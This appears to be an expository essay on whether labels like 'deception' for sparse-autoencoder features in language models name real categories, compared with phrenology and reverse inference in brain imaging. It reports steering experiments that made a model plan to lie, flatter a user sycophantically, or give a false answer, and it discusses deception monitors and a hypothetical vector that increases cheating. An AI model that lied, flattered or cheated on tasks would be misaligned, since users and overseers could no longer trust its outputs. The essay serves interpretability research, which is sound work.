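# The cognitive ontology problem and the labels given to features in language models

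## What does it mean to label a feature "deception"?

A cognitive ontology is the set of mental categories, and relations among them, that a theory of the mind assumes to exist. Psychology textbooks have separate chapters on memory, attention, language and emotion, and a scientist who designs an experiment on attention has already assumed that it is distinct from memory. The cognitive ontology problem is the question of whether such categories match the organisation of the system under study or come from the people who study it. Neuroscientists and philosophers have long debated this question about the brain.

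Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, raise the problem again. Researchers can record every number inside such a model as it processes text, and they name the patterns they find. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described millions of patterns inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including some named for secrecy, sycophantic praise and treacherous turns. These names now matter in practice, because Anthropic tried out labelled patterns as tools in its February 2026 assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. How well a monitor for "deception" works depends on how closely that label matches what the pattern does.

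### Mental categories and kinds

In biology and computer science, an ontology is a formal account of the types of thing in a domain, with their properties and relations. Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues (2014), who give this definition in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, expect most researchers to agree that an ontology of the mind needs at least perception, attention, short- and long-term memory, decision-making, language and emotion. Researchers agree less beyond that list. A search for "memory" in one online repository of biomedical ontologies returned more than 150 terms from 30 ontologies, and the definitions of such basic terms sometimes conflicted.

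When someone looks at a colander and cannot find the word for it, the problem could be one of memory or of language. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) discusses this ambiguity and describes a study of three people with profound amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. They named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did, although standard clinical tests had shown no typical language deficit in any of them. The naming scores fit two explanations: finding a word may be partly a kind of remembering, or the damage may have hurt two separate abilities. Neuroscientists called for an ontology informed by brain data in 2005, and Piai and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed ontology.

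Most of the candidate categories come from folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of belief, desire, emotion and intention that people use to explain behaviour. For example, someone who knows nothing about Anna's brain can still explain that she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. "Deception" belongs to this vocabulary too, because calling a person deceptive is a claim about what they believed and intended.

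Whether a folk category is also useful to a science depends on whether it picks out a kind, which is a category whose members share causes and effects, so that learning about some helps predict others. Dogs are a kind, so a vet who has treated a hundred of them knows a good deal about the next one. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) contrasts dogs and hurricanes with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and have nothing else in common. Social conventions can also create kinds. In many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy and political views, so "unmarried man" supports predictions even though marriage is a convention. An engineered system could therefore have kinds of its own.

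Scientists do drop categories that are no longer useful, as they did with the four humours and hysteria. More often they dispute how broad a category should be. Khalidi mentions the view that "memory" covers several different things, while "episodic memory" (of events) and "semantic memory" (of facts) are each a kind. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes a category a kind, but for a language model the practical test is whether findings about one case carry over to others. If "deception" names a kind inside the model, what researchers learn from its internal activity during a bluff at cards should help them predict its activity when it conceals a financial trade. The first case will teach them little about the second if "deception" is more like "round and green".

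### From text to activations

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the two parts of each layer. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so the list for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The feed-forward part then transforms each list further. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats the process.

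An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position in the text. These numbers are unlabeled, and everything that follows is based on them.

Early work tried to interpret a model's internal numbers one at a time, by looking for the meaning of single neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward part. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so no short description fits it. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed proportions among many numbers at once, just as north-east is a direction on a map although neither axis points that way.

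Templeton and colleagues rely on two hypotheses in their search for features. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in the space of its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than this space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, with a little interference between them. Templeton and colleagues say they find this picture useful but still not much tested, and they think it plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes. Any label on a direction is subject to the same uncertainty, because it assumes that a direction is the right sort of thing to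 label.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Write $x$ for an activation. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed bias, $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, $F$ is the number of directions, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which direction $i$ is present in this activation. The autoencoder computes each strength with a learned set of weights $w_i$ and an offset $c_i$, and sets any negative result to zero:

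$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

A feature is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its activation strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers also use the word for neurons, directions in general and parts of circuits, but that the dictionary sense is the dominant one today.

Training adjusts all the directions, weights and offsets so as to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

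$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\lVert d_i \rVert$, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

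To see what the penalty does, suppose activations had only two numbers, and take $x = (3, 4)$ with no bias. Let the dictionary hold three directions of length one: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Three units of $(1, 0)$ plus four units of $(0, 1)$ rebuild $x$ exactly, and so do five units of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two-feature description has a penalty of $7\lambda$ and the one-feature description has a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the one-feature description. Since both are exact, this preference comes from the penalty, which the researchers chose. Whether the later layers of the network treat $(3, 4)$ as one thing or two remains an open question.

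Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

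Nothing in the training objective refers to meaning. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy plus sparsity is a proxy for what they want, and that they have no agreed standard for checking a dictionary. A label is just a phrase that a person, or more often another language model, writes after training to fit the texts on which a feature is most active. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, the texts include a remark about strong childhood memories and another about a rewarding career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions". A dictionary of a different size may also divide the same activity into different features to label.

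### Probes, concept vectors and steering

With a sparse autoencoder the researcher gets the directions first and looks for names later. Two older tools start from the name.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a human-supplied label from activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects texts, marks each as deceptive or honest, records the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. For the usual linear probe, the result is a direction and a threshold. A concept vector is a direction computed from examples that researchers have sorted by a concept chosen beforehand, most simply by subtracting one average from another:

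$$v = \text{mean}(x \text{ on deceptive texts}) - \text{mean}(x \text{ on honest texts})$$

The subtraction yields a direction for almost any two sets of text, even if they are sorted by something unrelated to their content. Obtaining a direction is therefore no evidence that the model has the concept, and a probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Joshi and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which probes on BERT, an early language model, identified each word's part of speech with over 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang then showed that probes of similar capacity could also reach high accuracy on labels assigned at random. When Elazar and colleagues removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT predicted words about as well as before, so the model may have made little use of that information even though researchers could extract it.

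Features are found without choosing a concept in advance, but neither of the following comparisons shows that they work better in general. For a handful of concepts, Templeton and colleagues compared features with directions they computed by subtracting activations on the same small sets of examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret the subtracted directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases those directions failed to steer the model as expected where the features had succeeded. They restrict this conclusion to cases with very few examples. Feldhus and Kopf cite results from Smith and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

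Steering means adding or removing a direction during computation to see how the output changes. With a concept vector $v$, the researcher replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can hold a feature at a chosen strength, or at zero. Templeton and colleagues held their sycophantic-praise feature at five times its highest observed value, then gave the model a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model called the user an unmatched genius, whereas without steering it had pointed out that the saying is old.

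Steering tests what a feature causes the model to do, which reading the texts that activate it cannot. But the strength of the steering matters, because setting a feature to five times its natural maximum puts the network into a state that ordinary text may never produce. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred. Steering with it made the model produce racist abuse, but this does not mean the model would do so in normal operation.

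### Three readings of one label

Suppose, then, that a feature carries the label "deception". The label could be making any of three claims.

On the *response* reading, the label means that the feature becomes active on text about deception. The labelling procedure tests this, and it can be true even if the model never misleads anyone. Novels, court reports and advice columns contain a lot of deceit, so a model needs some way to register it to predict such text well. Even on this reading, a label can be more precise than the texts support. The passages that most activate the "treacherous turns" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet include one about platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market and one about prosecutors who go back on their word. "Broken promises" might have fit these passages as well, and it is a less alarming label.

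On the *role* reading, the feature helps to compute deceptive output. That is a causal claim, and strong activity is poor evidence for it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off the active features one at a time to see which affected the answer, Sacramento. The features with the largest effects made sense: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. But the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of activity across the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a list of the most active features can miss most of the features that affect the answer most.

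For deception, the nearest evidence comes from steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the feature can push the model towards deceptive output at that strength, but the experiment does not test whether it contributes when the model misleads someone unprompted.

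The *state* reading makes the boldest claim, that the model is deceiving when the feature is active. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that would require. On a standard philosophical account, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to have a false belief. Lying is stating something false that the speaker does not believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes all produce false sentences without meeting these definitions. Deception therefore requires intentions and lying requires beliefs, and it is highly controversial whether language models have either.

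One option is to call a model deceptive whenever it persistently misleads users in predictable ways, whatever happens inside it. Williams and colleagues recognise that this definition conflicts with the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals, which assumes that internal states are part of what makes the behaviour deceptive. Someone who defines deception by its effects on users can measure it from transcripts and has no special need for features. The alternative is to look for internal states that function enough like beliefs and intentions. A probe that can tell true sentences from false ones is not enough to identify them, because such states would also have to drive the model's behaviour in ways that fit their content.

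An exchange in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows how the three readings differ. A user asks Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model replies that it has. The reply is false because the model's architecture does not allow this kind of forgetting.

On the response reading, a "deception" feature responds to text about deception, but nobody in the exchange mentions lying or trickery, so it has nothing obvious to respond to. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the reply. The texts that activate it most strongly include one about a character in "a terrible quandary". When they held this feature at twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not actually forget it. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

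So a feature whose label has nothing to do with deception can determine whether the reply is true, which bears on the role reading. Increasing the conflict feature's activity made the answer honest. This shows that extra activity can block the false reply, but not what the feature was contributing at its ordinary strength when the model gave that reply.

The exchange does not show whether the state reading is correct. Templeton and colleagues observed an untrue answer, though they present the case as one of detecting and correcting deception. The model may have computed that the word was still available and misled the user anyway. It may have treated the request as a game and played along, as a person might. Or it may have had no usable information about its own architecture, in which case the reply was simply an error. Conversely, if the same user had then asked for the story of the Trojan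 Horse, a deception feature could easily have been active throughout a truthful answer.

Templeton and colleagues warn readers to distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in the real world. The distinction matters in practice, since most features with deception-related labels in *The Secret Agenda* (2025) stayed inactive while models lied in a game.

### Whose categories?

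Someone could accept all of this and still want to keep the label because it is useful. Joshi and colleagues call an explanation instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as prediction or control, and ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there. They think that much interpretability research implies faithfulness but shows only adequacy. For a "deception" label to be faithful, the feature would have to correspond to something the model really computes with. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly argues that being able to describe a feature does not establish that the description captures the feature's role in the computation. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) goes further and treats human categories as scaffolding that researchers inevitably use when they simplify a large model enough to understand it.

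A useful category can differ from the one a network uses, even in a very simple setting. Othello-GPT is a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for directions that stood for "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", which is how most people would describe a board. Templeton and colleagues recount that the model instead represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The human description was also correct, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two.

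For deception, we have no equivalent of the exact rule that converts between the two candidate descriptions in Othello, and no board to check the answer against. Do labels such as "deception", "desperation" and "reasoning" name kinds that a language model itself computes with, or do they impose human kinds on a computation that is organized differently?

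## What went wrong when phrenologists named the faculties of the mind?

Phrenology was an early attempt to match mental categories to the parts of a physical system, and the matches were wrong. It grew out of faculty psychology, the view that the mind consists of separate faculties, each responsible for one kind of mental work. Philosophers before 1800 usually listed perception, judgment and memory, though some argued for four or five higher faculties. Many placed the faculties in the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain.

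Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a physician in Vienna, thought that the usual list of faculties divided the mind in the wrong places. As Eling and Finger (2019) explain in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive*, Gall saw perception and memory as features of every faculty. A faculty for music covers hearing music, making it and remembering melodies, and a faculty for mathematics has its own memory. Gall held this view because people's talents are uneven. Someone may paint excellent portraits and be poor at mathematics, which is hard to explain if both rely on the same judgment and the same memory. This is a reasonable argument about cognitive ontology, and it can be tested, because it implies that people can have a good memory for one subject and a bad memory for another.

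### How Gall arrived at 27 faculties

Gall believed that a well-developed region of the brain pushes out the skull above it, and that he could therefore read a person's faculties from the shape of the head. The idea went back to his schooldays. According to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* (2026), he recalled that classmates with a good memory for words often had bulging eyes, and he inferred that verbal memory had its own area in the frontal lobes.

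An early journal notice catalogued as *Book Reviews* describes the method of Gall and his assistant Johann Spurzheim. They started with a person famous for some quality and looked for anything peculiar in the shape of the head. If several people with the same quality had a similar bump, they suspected an organ beneath it. They then examined animals that showed the quality as an instinct. Gall looked for extreme cases, such as criminals, the insane and gifted musicians, and built up a large collection of skulls and casts.

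Gall then gathered confirming cases, the most for the reproductive drive, which he placed in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain just above the neck. Stallions and bulls have thicker necks than geldings and oxen, which he attributed to a larger cerebellum. He held the neck of a young widow during her convulsions and felt great heat there. In one hospital he heard a woman shouting obscenities, and he promised to renounce all his opinions if the back of her skull was not remarkably large. Gall reported that the attendants checked and found that it was.

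The hospital story shows that Gall was willing to make predictions. But the attendants knew what they were looking for, and the story includes no measurements of the quieter patients, whose skulls may have been just as large. Gall was also quick to dismiss evidence against him. Several anatomists held that the cerebellum is fully developed by the age of two, which counted against his claim that it was the organ of sexual desire. He replied that his own observations showed otherwise.

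Gall's final list had 27 faculties. *Johann Gaspar Spurzheim*, a short biography, reports that humans shared 19 of them with animals. The other eight were comparative sagacity, metaphysical spirit, wit, poetic ability, moral sense, mimicry, religious instinct and firmness. *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs* (Eling and Finger, 2019) compared notes taken at his lectures and found earlier faculties for a vital force, self-preservation and the choice of food, which he later dropped. After Gall's death the list grew again, and by 1846 some of his successors listed more than 200 organs, covering the face and neck as well as the skull.

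Phrenologists' method gave them no way to tell when to stop adding faculties. Any trait that people had a word for could become a faculty once someone found a few heads to support it.

### Flourens, Broca and two separate errors

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of animals, mostly birds, and watched what they could no longer do. He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement and has nothing to do with reproduction. Gall objected that cutting out brain tissue is too imprecise to support such conclusions.

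Flourens also sliced away the cerebral hemispheres, where Gall had placed his other 26 organs. An 1846 review of *Phrenology Examined*, the English translation of Flourens's book, quotes it at length. He reported that an animal could lose a large slice from the front, back, top or side without losing any faculty. As he cut further, its intelligence weakened as a whole and then disappeared. He inferred that the hemispheres work as a single organ. He also noted that birds care for their young although they lack the posterior lobes, where Gall had put the love of offspring.

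Some of Flourens's objections concerned the list of faculties itself. Gall had treated human pride and the instinct that leads some animals to live at high altitudes as one faculty, as if both were a sense of elevation. Flourens also complained that if every faculty has its own memory and judgment, then a person has 27 memories and 27 judgments.

The reviewer, a self-declared phrenologist, called these objections serious but not fatal, and expected better observations to lead to better charts. Flourens's experiments counted against Gall's locations much more directly than against his categories, because a phrenologist could accept all the results about the cerebellum and move the reproductive drive somewhere else.

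Flourens was wrong about the hemispheres, partly because an experimenter can only notice the loss of an ability that the animal can display, and a pigeon can't display verbal memory. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who had lost the ability to speak, and his work and Carl Wernicke's linked language to areas of the cortex roughly around the ear. The textbook chapter *Physiologists of Mind* presents this work as the revival of localization, the theory that different parts of the brain do different things. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, note that phrenologists had put the organ of language below the eye.

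Broca relied on damage in the brain, where phrenologists had relied on the shape of the skull, but he kept their category. The title of his paper still used the vocabulary of faculty psychology, referring to the seat of the "faculty" of articulate language.

Phrenologists made two errors that are easy to confuse. They measured the skull, which reveals very little about the brain beneath it. They also used a bad list of faculties, which included language but also categories such as "veneration", their name for a faculty of reverence. A better measure can correct the location they gave for language. But if "veneration" does not name any one thing that the brain does, it has no correct location, and a better measure will only produce a more precise location for it.

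### Testing the bumps with modern scans

Parker Jones and colleagues tested the measure with magnetic resonance images of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Software traced the outer surface of each head and calculated its curvature at 40,962 points. The team used the volunteers' questionnaire answers and cognitive test results as stand-ins for 23 of Gall's faculties. The number of sexual partners stood for amativeness (the reproductive drive), beef consumption for destructiveness, and working as a lawyer for combativeness. They left out four faculties, including the sense of God and religion, for lack of a suitable stand-in. They then dropped about half of the 23, mainly because too few volunteers had the relevant jobs.

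For the remaining faculties, they tested whether the stand-in was related to the curvature of the scalp at each point, adjusting for age and sex. With 40,962 points, some relations will look strong by chance, so they set a stricter threshold to correct for the number of comparisons, and no relation passed it. They also found that the folding of the brain explained very little of the curvature of the scalp above it.

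The stand-ins were loose, and the team admits to choosing them partly in fun. A person can eat beef every day without being destructive, for example, so the result is weak evidence about any single faculty. The comparison between scalp and brain is more damaging because it does not depend on the stand-ins. If bumps on the head do not follow the shape of the brain, Gall's measure fails for any list of faculties.

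The study leaves the list untested. Parker Jones and colleagues did not compare the stand-ins with the brain itself, because neuroscientists already know of many relations between lifestyle and brain structure. They do list modern brain-imaging studies whose topics resemble Gall's faculties, adapting a comparison that the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack made in 2010:

| Gall's faculty | What the modern study examined | Brain region |
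|---|---|---|
| Amativeness | Looking at a romantic partner or at other people | Basal ganglia |
| Love of approbation | Judging oneself or others | Medial prefrontal cortex |
| Cautiousness | Avoidance of harm | Nucleus accumbens |
| Number | Skill at arithmetic | Angular gyrus |

Four of Gall's faculties seem to have locations in the brain when researchers look there instead of at the scalp. Either Gall was right about these four, or finding a location for a faculty is easier than it sounds.

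### A phrenologist with a brain scanner

Daniel Bub in 2000 and Poldrack in 2010 each imagined a phrenologist with a functional scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow as a person performs a task. To locate veneration in the brain, she might show religious volunteers pictures of people they revere, then pictures of strangers, and subtract the second set of scans from the first. Some regions will almost certainly be more active for the revered people. But the two sets of pictures also differ in how familiar they are, how much emotion they arouse and how many memories they call up. Bub worried that researchers credit such inevitable differences to whichever mental function they set out to find.

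Gessell (2021) illustrates the idea in *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, a story about a scientist who secretly believes that Immanuel Kant worked out the correct psychology in the 1780s. Hermann scans people while they read and consider statements, and finds regions that are consistently active when they exercise what Kant called the faculty of judgment. He then finds separate regions for judgments of quality (whether a statement affirms or denies) and of relation (such as "if" and "then"), and connected networks for quantity and modality. When his department also demands behavioural evidence, he produces it. His colleagues cannot fault the work, and they realize that they might have been Kantians if the history of psychology had gone differently.

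The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Researchers who turn almost any mental vocabulary into tasks will find brain activity and behaviour that reliably go with its terms.
2. Some of these vocabularies are incompatible, so they cannot all be right.
3. Evidence that would turn up whether or not a vocabulary is right gives no reason to prefer it to its rivals.

It follows that reliable correlates give us no reason to prefer our present vocabulary. Probability theory makes the third premise precise. Let $V$ be the claim that a vocabulary is right and $E$ the discovery of a reliable correlate for one of its terms. Then

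$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(\text{not } V \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid \text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much the discovery should change our minds. If we would find a correlate 98% of the time when the vocabulary is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong (invented numbers), the fraction is about 1.03. Someone who began 50% confident that the vocabulary is right should end up less than 51% confident.

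Gessell distinguishes this problem from reverse inference, the practice of using activity associated with a mental function to conclude that the function is occurring. Researchers who do this assume the list of functions is correct and try to identify which one is occurring, whereas Hermann's results cast doubt on the list itself.

### Do rival vocabularies fit equally well?

Hermann's perfect results are fictional, so the first premise needs other support. Gessell argues that effects are easy to find in psychology and that some brain activity accompanies everything a person does. Correlates are not guaranteed, however, since the phrenology study's careful search of nearly 6,000 scalps found none. Finding them depends on how much information the measure carries about what a person is thinking or doing. The scalp carries almost none, whereas brain activity carries a great deal, so the premise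 is plausible for brain scans.

Saying that the vocabularies fit equally well is a further claim, because a vocabulary also has to predict what happens in new cases. Gall claimed, for example, that each faculty has its own memory. If he was right, damage in one place should harm memory for music or for mathematics and leave the rest alone. But damage to the hippocampus usually harms new memories of events whatever they are about, which fits the older category of memory better than Gall's separate memories. An intervention on the brain can therefore be evidence against a way of dividing the mind, if the rival divisions predict different patterns of loss.

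Gessell's own example of Kantian research allows a similar test. People with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, see movement as a series of still frames. A Kantian might explain this as a failure to combine separate sensations into a single experience, and could study patients with brain damage or disrupt the ability with magnetic stimulation, as other neuroscientists do. But if the power of combining is general, its failure should cause trouble elsewhere, perhaps in hearing a series of notes as a melody. If the fault is instead in a specialized mechanism for motion, the ability to hear melodies should be unaffected. A Kantian could avoid the test by saying that combining has a separate part for each sense, but the theory would then be closer to the one it was supposed to replace.

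Neuroscientists have disagreed about how often brain imaging can supply such tests. *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) argues that scans can decide between psychological theories if mental functions map systematically onto brain structures. Page (2006), in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, replies that the theories often make no predictions about scans, and that knowing where a process happens explains little about how it works. Both positions are compatible with the point about Hermann. A scan helps to choose between two vocabularies only if they predict different scans, and finding a region for "judgment" does not test such a difference.

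Gessell accepts that brain data can help compare two categories, but denies that it can decide between whole vocabularies, because researchers need some mental vocabulary to design a task and interpret the result. They do need one to interpret the result, but they can describe many results without one. A Kantian and a modern psychologist could agree beforehand on what to ask a patient to do and which answers each theory predicts. If the two theories always predicted the same answers, it would be unclear in what sense they were incompatible. They might be two descriptions of the same thing, like the two ways of describing an Othello board.

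Gessell discusses a personality inventory that psychologists in China developed, with categories such as "Face" and "Ren Qing" (relationship orientation). These categories form a factor that does not reduce to the standard Western model of five personality traits. Gessell suggests that there may be no fact about whether Ren Qing is real. But if the Chinese inventory captures patterns of behaviour that the five traits miss, the two vocabularies do not fit the data equally well, and the data has revealed a gap in the Western model.

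The argument therefore undermines a common kind of evidence for a mental category, the discovery that it has a reliable correlate. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* (2024) makes the related point that a finding can be robust and still reflect a statistical artefact or a local custom. The argument leaves open whether other evidence could favour one vocabulary over another. Gessell concludes that we should choose mental categories for their usefulness and give up on finding the true ones. Poldrack, who told a version of the phrenologist's story himself, still uses data to refine the categories. In a 2020 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 092 Russ Poldrack*, he said that many of our present divisions of the mind are "almost certainly wrong", meaning that they do not reflect how the brain organizes its computations. This criticism assumes that the brain has an organization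 that the categories could reflect.

### Veneration and the four humours in a language model

Suppose a phrenologist applies the same test to a language model. She collects 500 passages in which someone feels reverence and 500 similar passages in which nobody does, computes a concept vector for veneration from the two sets, and tries it on new text. The vector would probably be more active on a pilgrim's description of a shrine than on a plumber's description of a boiler. Adding it to the model's activations as the model writes would probably make the writing more reverent.

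A physician who believes in the four humours could do the same. Humoral medicine explained temperament by the balance of four bodily fluids. A choleric person, for example, was quick to anger because of too much yellow bile. The physician would sort descriptions of people into choleric, melancholic, sanguine and phlegmatic, and compute a vector for each. The choleric vector would probably respond to new descriptions of irritable people, and steering with it would probably produce irritable characters.

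A phrenologist looking for reverence in a language model and a physician looking for yellow bile would both have reason to expect success, whether or not their theories of the mind were correct. A model learns to predict text, and reverent or irritable people speak in recognizable ways, so its activations probably carry information about almost any distinction that affects how people write. Success on new text and at steering would not show that the theory of yellow bile is correct, so the same results cannot by themselves show that "deception" or "desperation" are categories that the model computes with. Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not whether the label correctly describes what the direction does.

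A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without using the categories of humoral medicine, but someone still has to name them. Gessell describes researchers who used a statistical method to find four networks in hundreds of brain scans, then called them "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual", names that came from earlier studies. Similarly, a humoral physician who read the passages that most activate a feature for angry characters would label it "choleric", and the label would fit the passages.

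Old vocabularies may suit a language model better than they suit the brain, because the model learned from text by people who used them. For centuries many writers believed in the humours, so a model that has to predict their writing might represent "choleric" as a category, much as it represents characters from novels. The label would then correctly describe the text the vector responds to, but it would not show that the model has a temperament, or that the category plays any part when the model is doing something else.

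These thought experiments suggest a control for real experiments, which we can call a *rival-vocabulary control*. Suppose researchers find that adding a "desperation" vector makes a model cheat more often on tasks it cannot complete. They could build a "choleric" vector from the same number of passages, add it at the same layer and strength, and measure how often the model cheats. If cheating rises just as much, the result gives no reason to prefer "desperation" to "choleric". If cheating rises only with the desperation vector, on tasks unlike those in the original passages, then researchers could use the label "desperation" to predict something they could not predict with "choleric".

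Such controls are much easier to run on a model than on people, because researchers can give the same model the same task with each vector in turn. How informative the controls are depends largely on which alternative label the researchers choose, though. "Desperation" can easily fit better than "choleric", so a vector for repeated failure or a looming deadline would be a harder test of whether "desperation" is the right word.

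## Can a mental function be inferred from an activation?

Researchers make a reverse inference when they take a list of mental functions for granted and use brain activity to work out which one is occurring. Treating an active "deception" feature as a sign that a model is lying is the same kind of inference.

In most brain-imaging experiments, researchers give people a task, such as reading, and look for the regions that become active. This doesn't show that a person with activity in those regions is reading, because other tasks may activate the same regions. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of papers that inferred mental functions from activity anyway. One team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine. The team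 concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

An activation doesn't prove that a particular mental function is engaged, but it can make that probable. In Poldrack's weather example, it rains on 20% of days, clouds cover the sky on 30%, and every rainy day is cloudy. Clouds don't prove that it is raining, but they raise the chance of rain from 20% to 67%. They would be much weaker evidence in a place where the sky is nearly always grey.

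### Broca's area as evidence of language

Let $M$ be the claim that a mental function is occurring and $A$ the observation that a region is active. The formula for Hermann's correlates was one form of Bayes' rule. Another form gives the probability of the function once we have seen the activity:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

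Poldrack estimated these quantities for Broca's area, which neuroscientists have linked to language since the 1860s. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions, and counted how many showed activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

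The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5% of the others (199 of 2,353). Someone who starts out 50% confident that a task involves language should therefore end up 69% confident after seeing the activity:

$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

The ratio of the two rates (19% to 8.5%), called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. So activity in the best-known language region of the brain is only weak evidence of language.

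The region is not very selective. More than half of the comparisons that activated it in the database did not involve language. A region active in every language task would be no better as evidence if it were also active in 44% of other tasks, because the ratio of the two rates would be the same.

Poldrack found that smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually draw it, has about the same volume as a cube 28 millimetres wide.

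His estimate also depends on how the database sorts experiments. BrainMap used broad categories such as "language", "memory" and "attention", and people may silently use words during a task classified as "reasoning". In that case, some of the 199 other comparisons did involve language, and the region is more selective than it appears in the table. Poldrack concluded that powerful reverse inference would first require a more detailed cognitive ontology. We therefore have to decide what counts as an instance of a function before we can measure how well an activation indicates it.

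Researchers can also start from a higher prior probability. If they already know that a person is reading, activity in a suitable region may be good evidence that she is working out the spelling of a word, even if the same activity would mean little in someone listening to music. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) accept in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that such restricted inferences may be feasible.

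### What decoding can recover from the whole brain

Some regions are much less selective than Broca's area. Poldrack and Yarkoni list studies that found activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, during pain, sustained attention, error monitoring and the processing of speech sounds. A single study compares too few tasks to show how selective the region is. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011) introduced Neurosynth, a system that automatically collects results from published papers. It covered more than 10,000 studies by the time of the 2016 review. Chang and colleagues used it to show that nearly every kind of task activates the anterior insula, but activity there is most strongly associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response.

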